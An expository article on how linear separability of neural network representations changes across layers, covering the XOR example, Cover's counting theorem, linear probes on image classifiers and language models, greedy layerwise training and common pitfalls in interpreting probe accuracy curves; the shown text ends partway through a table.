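# How linear separability of representations changes across the layers of a neural network

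## Layers, representations and linear separability

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer transforms a vector of numbers and passes the result to the next. A network that classifies photographs starts from pixel values and ends with one score per category, and the vectors in between are its internal representations of the photograph. To find out what a network has computed at each depth, researchers often measure how well a flat boundary separates the representations of inputs that have some property from those of inputs that lack it. In networks trained to classify, this separation usually improves with depth. In language models, it is often best somewhat past the middle and worse near the output. Neither pattern is obvious in advance, because training rewards only the final output.

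### What a layer computes

A standard layer applies an affine map, which multiplies the input vector x by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of offsets b, and then passes every coordinate of the result through a fixed nonlinear function g:

h = g(Wx + b)

A common choice of g is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. GELU and SiLU are smooth functions with a similar shape. The vector h is the layer's representation of the input. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe a classifier as a network that builds h and then runs logistic regression on it. One more matrix maps the last representation linearly to a score for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. Such a network can classify inputs correctly only if its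 earlier layers have arranged the classes so that flat boundaries separate them.

Two sets of points are linearly separable if some hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and so on) has all of one set on one side and all of the other set on the other. If no hyperplane separates them perfectly, the best accuracy a linear classifier can reach measures their degree of separability.

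One need not wait for the last layer to try a linear classifier. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted one at many points in a network and called it a probe. For a representation h it computes

softmax(Wh + b)

where W and b now belong to the probe and the network itself stays frozen. Alain and Bengio compare the probes to thermometers placed at many locations at once, since fitting them has no effect on the network. The fitting problem is convex, so it has no local minima to get stuck in. The labels can be the classes the network was trained on, and with those Alain and Bengio found accuracy rising almost without interruption from layer to layer. They can equally be any other property of the input, a concept such as the sentiment of a sentence or the truth of a statement.

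A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, keeps a running vector for each token (a word or part of a word). The vector starts as the token's embedding, and every layer adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Its width ranges from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. When researchers probe "layer 20" of a language model, they usually probe the residual stream after that layer.

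Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream's structure as deeply linear, but the computer scientist John Hewitt objects in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that the stream is additive, which is a weaker property. Activation functions and normalisation steps make each term in the sum a nonlinear function of the stream below it. Adding a vector at one layer therefore changes the outputs of all later layers in ways that no linear rule predicts. The architecture doesn't guarantee that a concept a probe reads well at one layer will stay readable at later layers, so this has to be measured.

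### Four points that no line can divide

The smallest example of a layer creating linear separability uses the logical function XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Its four input points are the corners of a square, with (0,1) and (1,0) in one class and (0,0) and (1,1) in the other. Suppose a line separated the classes, so that w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b was positive on the first pair and negative on the second. The two values for the first pair add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, which must then be positive. The two values for the second pair have the same sum, which must be negative, so no such line exists. A linear classifier can classify at most three of the four points correctly, or 75%.

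Jurafsky and Martin work through a network with a layer of two ReLU units, the first computing x₁ + x₂ and the second x₁ + x₂ − 1. They take the example from an earlier textbook.

| Input | XOR | After the affine map | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | (0,−1) | (0,0) |
| (1,1) | 0 | (2,1) | (2,1) |
| (0,1) | 1 | (1,0) | (1,0) |
| (1,0) | 1 | (1,0) | (1,0) |

After ReLU, h₁ − 2h₂ equals 1 for both points in the first class and 0 for both points in the second, so the line h₁ − 2h₂ = ½ separates the two classes.

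The middle column shows that the gain came from the ReLU. After the affine map alone, the points lie along a straight line with the XOR class in the middle and the other class at both ends, so no linear boundary can separate the two classes. ReLU changes only the −1 in the table, setting it to 0. This bends the line at (1,0), where both points of the XOR class sit, and a linear boundary can now separate them from the two ends.

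### Why the gain must come from the nonlinearity

The result for the four points holds for any affine map. A linear classifier applied after the map x → Mx + b computes v·(Mx + b) + c, which equals (Mᵀv)·x plus a constant. This is a linear classifier on x, so the map makes no new linear divisions of the data possible. If the map is also injective, meaning that it never sends two different vectors to the same place, it also preserves every existing division, because any weight vector w on the original space can be written as Mᵀv for some v. An injective affine map can therefore rotate or stretch the data, or embed it in a space with far more dimensions, without changing its linear separability.

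Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, turn this into theorems about partial separability, the usual condition of data inside a network. Their measure takes a target class A and a competing class B and considers only half-spaces that contain every point of A. Among these it picks the one that admits the fewest points of B. The directional linear separability measure is

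s(A,B) = 1 − (fewest points of B admitted) / (number of points in A)

The measure s equals 1 exactly when the classes are linearly separable, and it is negative when every half-space containing the target class also contains a larger number of points from the other class. For the XOR points, any half-plane containing the target points (0,1) and (1,0) also contains their midpoint (½,½). This is also the midpoint of (0,0) and (1,1), so the half-plane must contain at least one of those two points. With two target points and a minimum of one point from the other class, s is ½. After the ReLU layer, s is 1. The measure is called directional because swapping classes A and B can change its value. It never exceeds the best accuracy of a linear classifier, which can misclassify a few target points.

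Activation functions can reduce linear separability as well as increase it, since squashing negative values may push previously excluded points back among the target class. Wei and colleagues give a condition that rules out such a reduction. They take the best half-space before the activation and consider the direction perpendicular to its boundary. For ReLU, GELU and SiLU, they bound how far any point can lie in that direction after the activation, and they set a cutoff at the furthest position any target point could reach. If every competitor that was already excluded is guaranteed to land beyond the cutoff, s does not fall. If r further competitors are also guaranteed to land beyond it, s rises by at least r divided by the size of the target class. In 8,202 computed cases that met the condition, the actual gain was never below the guaranteed one. The condition is sufficient but not necessary,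 so an activation that fails it may still increase s.

The affine part of the layer still matters because it chooses the coordinates on which the activation acts. Wei and colleagues build a layer that contains pairs of opposite coordinates, g and −g. Each pair sums to zero before the activation and to |g| after ReLU, and no linear function of the input can compute |g|. With g = x₁ + x₂ − 1, this separates the XOR points again, since |g| is 1 on (0,0) and (1,1) and 0 on the other two. In 600 randomised tests of the construction, the affine stage left s unchanged every time, and the activation then raised it to 1.

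Wei and colleagues tested whether a trained network behaves this way, using a small Vision Transformer, a transformer that treats an image as a sequence of patches, trained on the 200 classes of the Tiny ImageNet dataset. In each of its 12 feed-forward blocks, where an affine expansion precedes a GELU, they checked for every class whether a hyperplane divides its training images from those of the other 199. Their search finds a lower bound on s, so a result of 1 proves separability and a lower result leaves the question open. At the end of training, the search proved 7 classes separable before the GELU of the first block and 177 after it. More than 7 may have been separable before the GELU, so the true size of the increase is uncertain. From the third block on, the search proved 177 classes separable both before and after the GELU. The affine expansion behaved as the theorem requires. When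 the researchers carried 72,000 boundaries across it, rounding changed 84 of 7.2 billion point memberships.

In these figures, exact separability of the training images reaches its maximum in the first of twelve blocks, so it cannot be used to measure what the other eleven contribute. A graded measure such as separation fuzziness, which compares the spread within classes to the spread between them, can still be used for this. The same network before training, with random weights, already had about 65 classes certified after the first GELU and between 101 and 111 from the third block on, so their separability did not result from training. The theorems also cover only one affine map followed by one activation, on a fixed set of points, and do not cover attention, residual additions or normalisation that depends on the input.

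### Less information, easier to read

There is an apparent paradox in all this. Each representation is a function of the one before it, so no layer can know anything about the label that the previous layer did not already contain. Information theory makes this precise in the data processing inequality. Write I(Y;h) for the mutual information between the label Y and a representation h, the number of bits by which knowing h reduces uncertainty about Y. For successive layers,

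I(Y;x) ≥ I(Y;h₁) ≥ I(Y;h₂) ≥ …

The pixels of an image hold at least as much information about its label as any layer does, but a linear probe does badly on pixels and well on deep layers. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with two versions of a photograph of a lion, the picture itself and a dump of the file in hexadecimal digits. The dump contains at least as much information as the picture, but it is of little use to a person trying to recognize the lion.

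Mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, and dropping that assumption removes the paradox. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a family V of predictors that the observer is allowed to use. Let H_V(Y|h) be the lowest expected log loss that any predictor in V achieves when given h, and H_V(Y) the lowest loss without it. The V-information is the difference:

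I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|h)

V-information equals Shannon's mutual information when V contains every possible predictor. When V contains only linear classifiers with a softmax, H_V(Y|h) is the loss of the best possible linear probe. V-information need not obey the data processing inequality, so processing can increase it. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an encrypted message in principle determines the plaintext, so Shannon's measure is the same for both, but a reader with ordinary computing power learns something only after decryption.

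The XOR points illustrate this. The input determines the label, so if all four points are equally likely, the mutual information with the label is 1 bit both before and after the layer. A linear probe on the raw input minimizes log loss by setting all its weights to zero and predicting 50% for every point, so the linear V-information is 0. After the ReLU layer, it is 1 bit. A line can still classify three of the four raw points correctly, so a linear classifier can beat chance on accuracy even though no linear probe can on log loss. The layer maps (0,1) and (1,0) to the same point, which discards only information irrelevant to the label.

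*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) measured how well a linear decoder can reconstruct a convolutional layer's input from its output in image classifiers. In seven of nine networks trained on ImageNet, the decoder recovered nearly all of the input's variance at the first layer but only 10% to 40% at the last, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one pixel. These figures are lower bounds on what can be recovered, because a better decoder would recover more. They also describe the layer's whole input, most of which may be irrelevant to the class. In such networks, probes that predict the class show the opposite trend, becoming more accurate in later layers.

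Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a transformer language model maps different prompts, which form a discrete set, to different representations, even though some of its components can merge different vectors on their own. The researchers found no collisions in billions of tests on six models, and their algorithm recovers the exact prompt from hidden activations. Such a model therefore never loses a property of the prompt. When a probe's accuracy rises or falls with depth, the property has become more or less accessible to a linear classifier.

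### Separability that comes free with dimension

A perfect score for a linear classifier can also mean nothing at all. Take N points in a space of d dimensions and give each one a label by tossing a coin. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, asked how often a hyperplane can separate the result. Of the 2ᴺ possible labellings, the number that a hyperplane through the origin can realise is

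C(N,d) = 2 × [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1) ]

provided the points are in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. The formula is older than Cover's report, which credits several predecessors. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives the short proof. Add one point to N existing ones. Each separable labelling of the old points extends to at least one labelling of the enlarged set, and it extends to two if some separating hyperplane can pass through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts that point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so there are C(N,d−1) labellings of this kind. Hence C(N+1,d) = C(N,d) + C(N,d−1), and repeating the step yields the sum.

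If N is no larger than d, every labelling is separable. At N = 2d, exactly half are separable, and in high dimensions the fraction falls abruptly around that point. With d = 1,000, all but roughly one in a million labellings of 1,800 points are separable, but only about one in 100,000 labellings of 2,200 points are. Cover concluded that a linear classifier has a capacity of two random patterns per adjustable weight. Adding an offset b to a probe lets its hyperplane miss the origin and gives it one more weight, so d + 1 replaces d. For four points in the plane, the formula then gives 14 separable labellings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are XOR and its reverse.

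If a language model's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can fit any labelling of 4,097 representations in general position, and half of all labellings of 8,194. Many sets of labelled sentences are no bigger than that. Early layers of image networks are even wider. Alain and Bengio note that the first layers of Inception v3 have a few million features, and they warn that probe measurements become meaningless once a probe can fit random labels. They reduced the number of features by sampling or pooling, and preferred validation error to training error.

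A result in Cover's report explains why held-out data help. When there are no more training points than dimensions, every new point in general position is ambiguous, meaning that some hyperplanes that fit the training labels perfectly put it in one class and others put it in the opposite class. A probe that has used its spare dimensions to fit labels assigned by coin toss will be right about held-out coin-toss labels half the time.

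The count also needs an adjustment for real representations, which seldom fill the space they sit in. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) notes that when the points lie in a subspace, the formula applies with the dimension of the subspace in place of that of the full space. This agrees with the invariance under affine maps, since copying 100-dimensional data linearly into 4,000 dimensions leaves it in a 100-dimensional subspace and makes it no easier to separate. A nonlinear layer can spread the same data over many more dimensions, and a wide one with random weights may do so even before training. Comparing probes across layers of different widths can therefore confound the arrangement of the classes with the number of dimensions available for separating them.

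## Probe accuracy rises with depth in trained classifiers

In most image classifiers, a linear probe fitted at each layer to predict the label the network was trained on scores higher on held-out data than the probe at the layer before. The claim covers only that label and only held-out accuracy, since exact separability of the training images can reach its maximum in the first block. The data processing inequality allows this pattern but doesn't require it, so the evidence for it comes from experiments.

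### An earlier measurement with kernels

Montavon, Braun and Müller (2011), in *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks*, tracked the same progress with a different instrument. At each layer they computed the similarity of every pair of images with a Gaussian kernel,

k(h,h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖² / 2σ²)

which is near 1 for representations that lie close together and near 0 for distant ones. They extracted the principal components of the resulting table of similarities, kept the d components with the most variance, and fitted a linear classifier to those. The classifier's error, e(d), is low at small d when a few smooth features of the representation are enough to tell the classes apart. Since the kernel is itself nonlinear, e(d) does not measure the linear separability of the raw activations, but it answers a closely related question.

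The networks had two hidden layers and learned from 10,000 images, either handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset or greyscale versions of the small photographs in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. With each successive layer, the classifier needed fewer components and made fewer errors.

How quickly the classes became separable with depth depended on the kind of network and how it was trained. On MNIST, a plain fully connected network separated the digits mostly in its first layers, which Montavon and colleagues described as solving the problem "greedily". A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image, separated them mostly in its last layers, as did a fully connected network that had first learned to model the images without labels. On CIFAR-10, the plain network made little progress until its last layer, while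 the other two progressed more evenly across their layers. A higher learning rate, longer training or a stronger penalty on large weights shifted the plain network's progress on MNIST towards the first layers.

An earlier conference paper by the same researchers, *Layer-wise analysis of deep networks with Gaussian kernels*, concluded that the best representations arise when a network discriminates only in its last layers. The CIFAR-10 results are evidence against this as a general rule. Of the three networks, the plain network was the one that discriminated only in its last layers, and it had the highest test error when trained on the full dataset, 48.1% compared with 32.4% for the convolutional network.

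### From digits to photographs

Alain and Bengio fitted their probes directly to the activations, without the kernel. Their first network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers and classified MNIST digits. They placed probes before and after every convolution, activation function and pooling step (pooling merges neighbouring positions of the image).

With random weights, before training, the probes' test error already fell from 8% to 2% along the network, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. Rising accuracy therefore does not prove that a network has learned anything, at least on a task as easy as MNIST. After training, the error fell at every step except for a small rise just before the activation of the first fully connected layer. Only an affine map separates that point from the previous one, and an affine map cannot improve the best possible linear classifier. Where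 the error fell across an affine step, the probe must have become easier to fit from limited data.

The second network was ResNet-50, trained on the 1,000 classes of photographs in ImageNet. It consists of 16 blocks, each of which adds its output to its input. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio pooled each channel over the whole image, leaving one number per channel. These are the validation errors:

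| Part of the network | Features per probe | Probe error, block by block |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 0.99 |
| Blocks 1–3 | 256 | 0.94, 0.89, 0.88 |
| Blocks 4–7 | 512 | 0.87, 0.82, 0.79, 0.76 |
| Blocks 8–13 | 1,024 | 0.77, 0.69, 0.67, 0.62, 0.57, 0.51 |
| Blocks 14–16 | 2,048 | 0.41, 0.39, 0.31 |

The probe error falls from 0.99 to 0.31, rising only once, from 0.76 to 0.77. Growth in the number of features along the network cannot explain most of this fall. Of the total drop of 0.68, 0.53 occurs between blocks with the same number of features, and the one rise occurs where that number doubles. Having more features could still help the later probes, especially compared with the probe on the input, which receives only three numbers per image, one for each colour. The error also falls unevenly, halving from 0.62 to 0.31 over the last five blocks.

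In Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, probe error after two weeks of training fell at almost every step from the first probe to the last. Alain and Bengio gave each probe a fixed random sample of 1,000 features from its layer. Layers ranged from about 4,000 features to 426,320, so the sample covered a quarter of the smallest layer but only about 0.2% of the largest. They acknowledged that no choice would have been quite fair, though 11 of the 17 probes drew on layers with more than 200,000 features.

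Alain and Bengio deliberately gave their last network a poor design. It had 128 fully connected layers of 128 units each, far too many for MNIST, and would ordinarily have failed to train. It trained successfully once they added a connection that carried the input past the first half of the network, but probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed layers, even though their weights were not zero. This problem was not visible in the training loss. Probe accuracy therefore commonly rises at every layer of a trained network, but a network can reach a low loss without this happening.

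The pattern Alain and Bengio found also holds in larger and newer networks. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) repeated the probing on ResNet-152 and a Vision Transformer, using 300 ImageNet classes. In ResNet-152, accuracy on the 300 classes peaked only at the end of the network, while accuracy on the coarser distinction between animals and objects levelled off around layer 124. In some very deep classifiers, however, accuracy on the training label levels off well before the end.

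Probe accuracy can peak before the last layer when the property being probed is outside the training objective. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) used linear probes on the layers of a pretrained Vision Transformer to estimate how far parts of a scene were from the camera. The mean error was lowest at layer 8, at 0.875 metres, and rose to 0.99 metres at layer 12, the last. The last layer still carried some information about distance, since the error was around 1.1 metres at every layer when the network had random weights.

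### Are trained networks greedy?

The training loss depends only on the final output, so it directly rewards linear separability only in the last representation. Alain and Bengio argue that any separability in earlier layers arises as a by-product, which is why the regularity of the curves surprised them. They suggested that this regularity points to a "greedy" aspect of the representations, but left the cause for others to find. Inception v3 is weaker evidence for the by-product argument than ResNet-50 because its training loss also acts on an intermediate layer, through an auxiliary classifier on a side branch.

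A greedy procedure takes the largest gain available at each step, regardless of later steps. Researchers can test whether ordinary training resembles this by training a network greedily and comparing the results.

Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2019), in *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet*, built convolutional networks one layer at a time. They trained each new layer together with a small auxiliary classifier on top of it, then froze the layer before adding the next, so no error signal passed from a later layer to an earlier one. A number k sets the depth of the auxiliary classifier. With k = 1 the classifier is linear, so the new layer is trained to make the classes as linearly separable as possible in its own output. With k = 2 or 3 the classifier has one or two convolutional layers of its own, so the new layer's output only needs to be a good input for a shallow network.

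For k = 1, adding a layer of the same shape cannot raise training error as long as the optimiser does no worse than copying the layer's input. The layer can make this copy by using the identity matrix as its weights, because applying ReLU twice gives the same result as applying it once. The previous auxiliary classifier would then produce the same error as before.

Belilovsky and colleagues used linear probes on CIFAR-10 to compare the layers of these networks. Separability rose with depth for every k. With k = 1, it rose fastest in the early layers but flattened out at a lower level than with k = 2 or 3. Deeper auxiliary classifiers led to a slower initial rise and a higher final level. Pursuing linear separability at every layer, as with k = 1, therefore resulted in less of it at the end.

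Final accuracy on ImageNet followed the same order, at 58.1% for k = 1, 65.7% for k = 2 and 69.7% for k = 3. Even the k = 1 network beat AlexNet, an influential early image classifier trained in the ordinary way, which reaches 56.5%. VGG-11, a standard design, reached 67.6% when trained with k = 3, against 67.9% with ordinary training. The gap between the values of k could also have other causes. The last auxiliary classifier stays in the finished network, so a larger k adds layers at the end, and only the networks with k = 2 and 3 used batch normalisation, a rescaling step that often helps training. The CIFAR-10 comparison avoids the first problem by applying the same linear probe to all the networks.

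In *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021) compared greedy training directly with end-to-end training, in which the error signal from the last layer reaches all the others. For greedy training, they divided a 32-layer ResNet into modules, each with its own linear classifier and loss. Test error on CIFAR-10 was 7.37% with end-to-end training, 10.30% with two greedy modules and 24.59% with sixteen. Probe accuracy in the greedy networks rose sharply within the first module or first few modules and only slightly after that. In the end-to-end network, probe accuracy started lower but kept rising, most in the later layers, and eventually exceeded that of the greedy networks.

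Wang and colleagues attribute the stall to lost information. They trained a convolutional network on each layer's representation to see how well the class could still be predicted, linearly or not. The result stayed level across all layers of the end-to-end network but dropped within the first few modules of the greedy networks. A small module trained to separate the classes immediately seems to discard features that it cannot yet use but that later layers would have needed.

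Sakamoto and Sato (2024) tested this explanation in *End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation*. They trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 layer by layer and again found that separability rose abruptly in the early layers and then plateaued. They then kept the layers before the plateau and retrained the rest together. If the early layers had preserved the useful features, this should have recovered most of the lost accuracy, but accuracy rose only from 89.9% to 90.8%, compared with 94.8% for end-to-end training. Both the layer-by-layer and the end-to-end network separated the training images perfectly, so the difference appeared only on test images.

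Ordinary training leaves the early layers less separable than they could be, which benefits the later layers, so it is not strictly greedy. Alain and Bengio's term "greedy" fits only in the loose sense that each layer improves on the last.

The harm done by greedy training depends on the loss and the width of the layers. *Putting An End to End-to-End* (2019) trained audio networks module by module with a self-supervised loss and probed them for the identity of the speaker. Each module improved on the one before, and the intermediate results were similar when the whole network was trained at once with the same kind of loss. The intermediate layers of a supervised end-to-end network did worse than both. In *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* (2026), also on self-supervised learning, wider layers helped greedy training more than end-to-end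 training. In the widest version of one small convolutional network, greedy training gave the better classifier. This would be expected if the harm comes from early modules with too little capacity to keep what later ones need, although the experiments by Wang and colleagues used labels and these did not.

### Separability while a network learns

The curves so far come mostly from finished networks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers*, followed separability during training, with a measure cheap enough to compute after every pass through the data. It starts from the Minkowski difference of two classes A and B, the set of all vectors a − b with a in A and b in B. The classes are linearly separable exactly when some direction w has a positive product with every one of these vectors. For classes that overlap, the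 measure is

LS₁(A,B) = max over w of |Σ w·(a − b)| / Σ |w·(a − b)|

where both sums run over all pairs. If every product has the same sign, the numerator equals the denominator and LS₁ is 1. Products of opposite sign cancel in the numerator and lower the value. For the four XOR points, the differences are (0,1), (0,−1), (1,0) and (−1,0). They add up to zero, so LS₁ is 0 for every w, although a line can classify three of the four points correctly. After the ReLU layer the differences are (1,0) and (−1,−1), each occurring twice. With w = (1,−2) all the products equal 1, and LS₁ is 1.

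To save time, Zhang and colleagues used the direction from the mean of one class to the mean of the other instead of searching for the best w, so their values are lower bounds on LS₁. Most of their tests used only two classes from CIFAR-10, airplanes and automobiles. Across eight kinds of network, including ResNet, VGG and a Vision Transformer, the measure rose in the hidden layers as training accuracy rose, and temporary drops in one tended to coincide with drops in the other. Layers nearer the output had higher values.

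The researchers also prove that in a network with one hidden layer and the best possible output weights, an update raises training accuracy exactly when it raises the separability of the hidden layer. This is close to true by definition, because the output of such a network is a linear classifier on that layer. The experiments also show that separability rises with training accuracy in layers far from the output, which the theorem does not cover.

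Zhang and colleagues also separated the effect of the labels from the effect of training itself, using a deep belief network, an older design whose layers first learn one at a time to model their input without labels. After this pretraining, every hidden layer was less separable than the raw images. Separability rose quickly once the researchers fine-tuned the whole network on the labels. The low values may be partly due to the shortcut, since a layer can be separable in a direction other than the line between the class means. Pretraining can still be useful despite low separability at this stage. Montavon and colleagues found that this kind of pretraining lowered the final test error on MNIST from 1.6% to 1.3%.

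### How many classes a layer can separate per neuron

Points are easier to separate in wider layers, whatever the network has learned. Counting separable classes per dimension corrects for this. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) treats all of a layer's representations of one class as a single object, called a manifold. Suppose a layer with N neurons represents P classes, and we assign each whole class to one of two groups by coin toss. The probability that some hyperplane separates the two groups drops sharply as P/N passes a critical value, as it does for single points. This critical value is the layer's classification capacity.

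The capacity for real classes lies between two limits given by Cover's count of separable labellings. If a layer maps every image of a class to the same point, each class counts as one point and the capacity is 2. If each of the P classes consists of M randomly scattered points, a hyperplane has to classify M × P unrelated points, and the capacity falls to 2/M.

Cohen and colleagues measured capacity in AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet. Capacity in the raw pixels was about as low as for randomly scattered points. It was around ten times higher in the last layers of AlexNet and VGG-16, with most of the increase near the end of the network. Capacity rose very little in networks with random weights. In contrast, Alain and Bengio found that random layers removed three quarters of the probe's error on MNIST. A likely reason for the difference is that ImageNet is a harder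 task. Belilovsky and colleagues list an accuracy of only 12.9% on ImageNet for a convolutional network with random weights.

The theory also relates capacity to the radius and dimension of each class's manifold. The radius is measured relative to the distance between class centres, and the dimension is the number of directions in which the manifold effectively spreads. Both include only variation that affects where a separating hyperplane can lie. In AlexNet, the mean dimension fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last feature layer, and the radius fell from above 1.4 in the pixels to 0.8. The centres of different classes also became less correlated, which leaves more room between them.

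To find out which change mattered more, the researchers replaced the manifolds with balls of the same radius and dimension, which had nearly the same capacity. When they held the radius at its value in the pixels, the balls still reached 90% of the full capacity in early layers and 55% in the last ones. When they held the dimension at its pixel value instead, capacity barely improved. Most of the gain therefore came from classes spreading in fewer directions.

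Dimension, however, first increases in the intermediate layers before it falls, and individual operations often have opposing effects. ReLU usually reduces the radius and the correlation between centres but increases the dimension. Pooling reduces radius and dimension but usually increases the correlation. In trained networks, a full sequence of convolutions, ReLUs and pooling consistently lowers the correlation and tends to lower radius and dimension. With random weights, the opposing effects produce almost no net gain.

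## What can distort a curve of probe accuracy against depth

If a probe scores higher at layer 20 of a network than at layer 10, the usual conclusion that layer 20 represents the concept more linearly follows only under three conditions. The two probes must have had an equal chance to succeed, received comparable vectors, and learned the concept instead of something correlated with it. Each condition can fail, and some failures change the slope of the whole curve.

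### Labels, width and penalties

Cover's count implies that probe accuracies are not directly comparable between layers of different widths, because a linear probe can separate the same points in more ways when the layer is wider. A transformer's residual stream has the same width at every layer, so this problem does not arise within one model, but it does between models of different widths.

Training probes on too few labels can distort even their held-out scores. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in seven sizes of the language model Qwen2.5. As they added labels, each probe's error fell from chance towards a floor. It fell halfway with about 8,200 labels in the smallest model and 240 in the largest. On the fitted curves, 1,000 labels bring the smallest model's probe 11% of the way to its floor and the largest model's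 81%. A comparison at 1,000 labels would therefore exaggerate the gap between the two floors. Wu and Wei compared models rather than layers, but probes on different layers of one model may also need different numbers of labels.

The penalty that keeps a probe's weights small can also favour some layers over others. A ridge probe, for example, minimises its squared error plus λ‖w‖². If one layer's activations are c times larger than another's, weights c times smaller give the same predictions, and the penalty on them is c² times smaller. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that activations in the language model OLMo-2 1B grow about eightfold from early to late layers. The same λ would then be about 64 times weaker in the late layers. This raises probe accuracy in those layers if the penalty was too strong, and lowers it if the penalty was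 needed to prevent overfitting.

Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, correct for this by setting the penalty strength λ in proportion to the variance along each layer's most variable direction. They probed Qwen3-4B for how many times a given letter occurred in a list. At a single layer, the probe predicted the exact count 63.3% of the time without a penalty and 67.1% with the best penalty strength. Differences of this size between neighbouring layers could therefore come from the penalty alone.

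Larger increases in probe accuracy between layers are easier to trust. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) varied the penalty 10,000-fold when probing TabPFNv2, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Accuracy still jumped by 29 to 32 percentage points between layers 8 and 9.

### Which vector the probe reads

A network produces one vector per token at each layer, but a probe for a property of the whole sentence needs a single vector. Some researchers average the token vectors, and others use the last one. At the embedding layer, the last token's vector contains no information about the words before it. If every sentence ends in a full stop, a last-token probe must start at chance, and its early rise in accuracy partly measures attention moving information to that position. An averaged vector contains information about every word even at the embedding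 layer.

Reblitz-Richardson averaged representations over tokens and probed them for moral content in pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Early in training, mean accuracy across the model's 16 layers reached about 95% and stayed there. A classifier given only which words occurred, with no language model, reached 86%, so a flat curve on such data is weak evidence of where the model computes moral meaning.

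Which readout works better also depends on the number of labels. Wu and Wei compared a last-token probe at one layer with a probe that scores every token using all layers. The last-token probe needed fewer labels to approach its best performance, but the larger probe overtook it with many labels. Because the two probes differ in more than pooling, the comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging.

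Probe accuracy also depends on where inside a transformer block the probe is applied. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied a small transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. Their probe for whether a square was empty scored 76.8% just before the first attention step and 98.9% just after it, both within the first layer. Some researchers probe individual attention heads and others probe the output of the whole attention block, as *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) notes, and neither of these is the residual stream.

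Two studies of "the last layer" may have used different vectors because of a software convention. Shaffy and colleagues point out that the vector a popular software library calls the "last hidden state" is taken after the model's last normalisation step, whereas they read the final residual stream before that step.

### Peaks and ceilings

Researchers often report the layer with the highest score. If they use the same test data to choose the layer and to score it, chance errors tend to inflate the reported score. For example, if the true accuracy is 90% at every layer, each accuracy measured on 200 independent test examples has a standard error of about 2 points. The highest of 32 layers' scores would then average about 94% if their errors were independent. Errors at neighbouring layers are correlated in practice, so the bias is usually smaller, but a peak still appears even when the true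 curve is flat.

Shaffy and colleagues avoid this bias by choosing the layer and the penalty on validation data and scoring the chosen probe once on held-out prompts. The chosen layer can still vary with the training data. *HalluTracer* (2026), which predicts whether a model's answers will be truthful, selected the best layer separately on each of five training folds. On one dataset of true and false statements, each model's best layer was the same in every fold for the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, but varied among three layers for the 14-billion version. Differences in peak depth between models mean little when they are no larger than this variation between folds.

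When all layers score near the maximum, accuracy no longer distinguishes between them. AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, has the same problem. On a linear scale, a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 looks as small as one from 0.70 to 0.71, but it halves the remaining error. Wu and Wei therefore plot 1 − AUROC on a logarithmic scale. They also built harder datasets, because on some public ones the probes scored near the maximum with only 32 labels.

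Reblitz-Richardson tried another remedy, adding random noise to the activations and measuring how much it took to push a probe's accuracy below 60%. Late layers seemed to tolerate 7 to 15 times as much noise as early ones. Dividing the noise by each layer's activation scale reduced that ratio to about 2, so most of the apparent gain in robustness with depth came from the larger activations in late layers.

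### Control tasks and untrained networks

A probe can also score well by recognising the input and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this in part-of-speech tagging, where the probe labels each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can learn the tags only by memorising them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

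Hewitt and Liang applied a linear probe to two layers of ELMo, an older recurrent language model, and to an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's trained word embeddings:

| Representation | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
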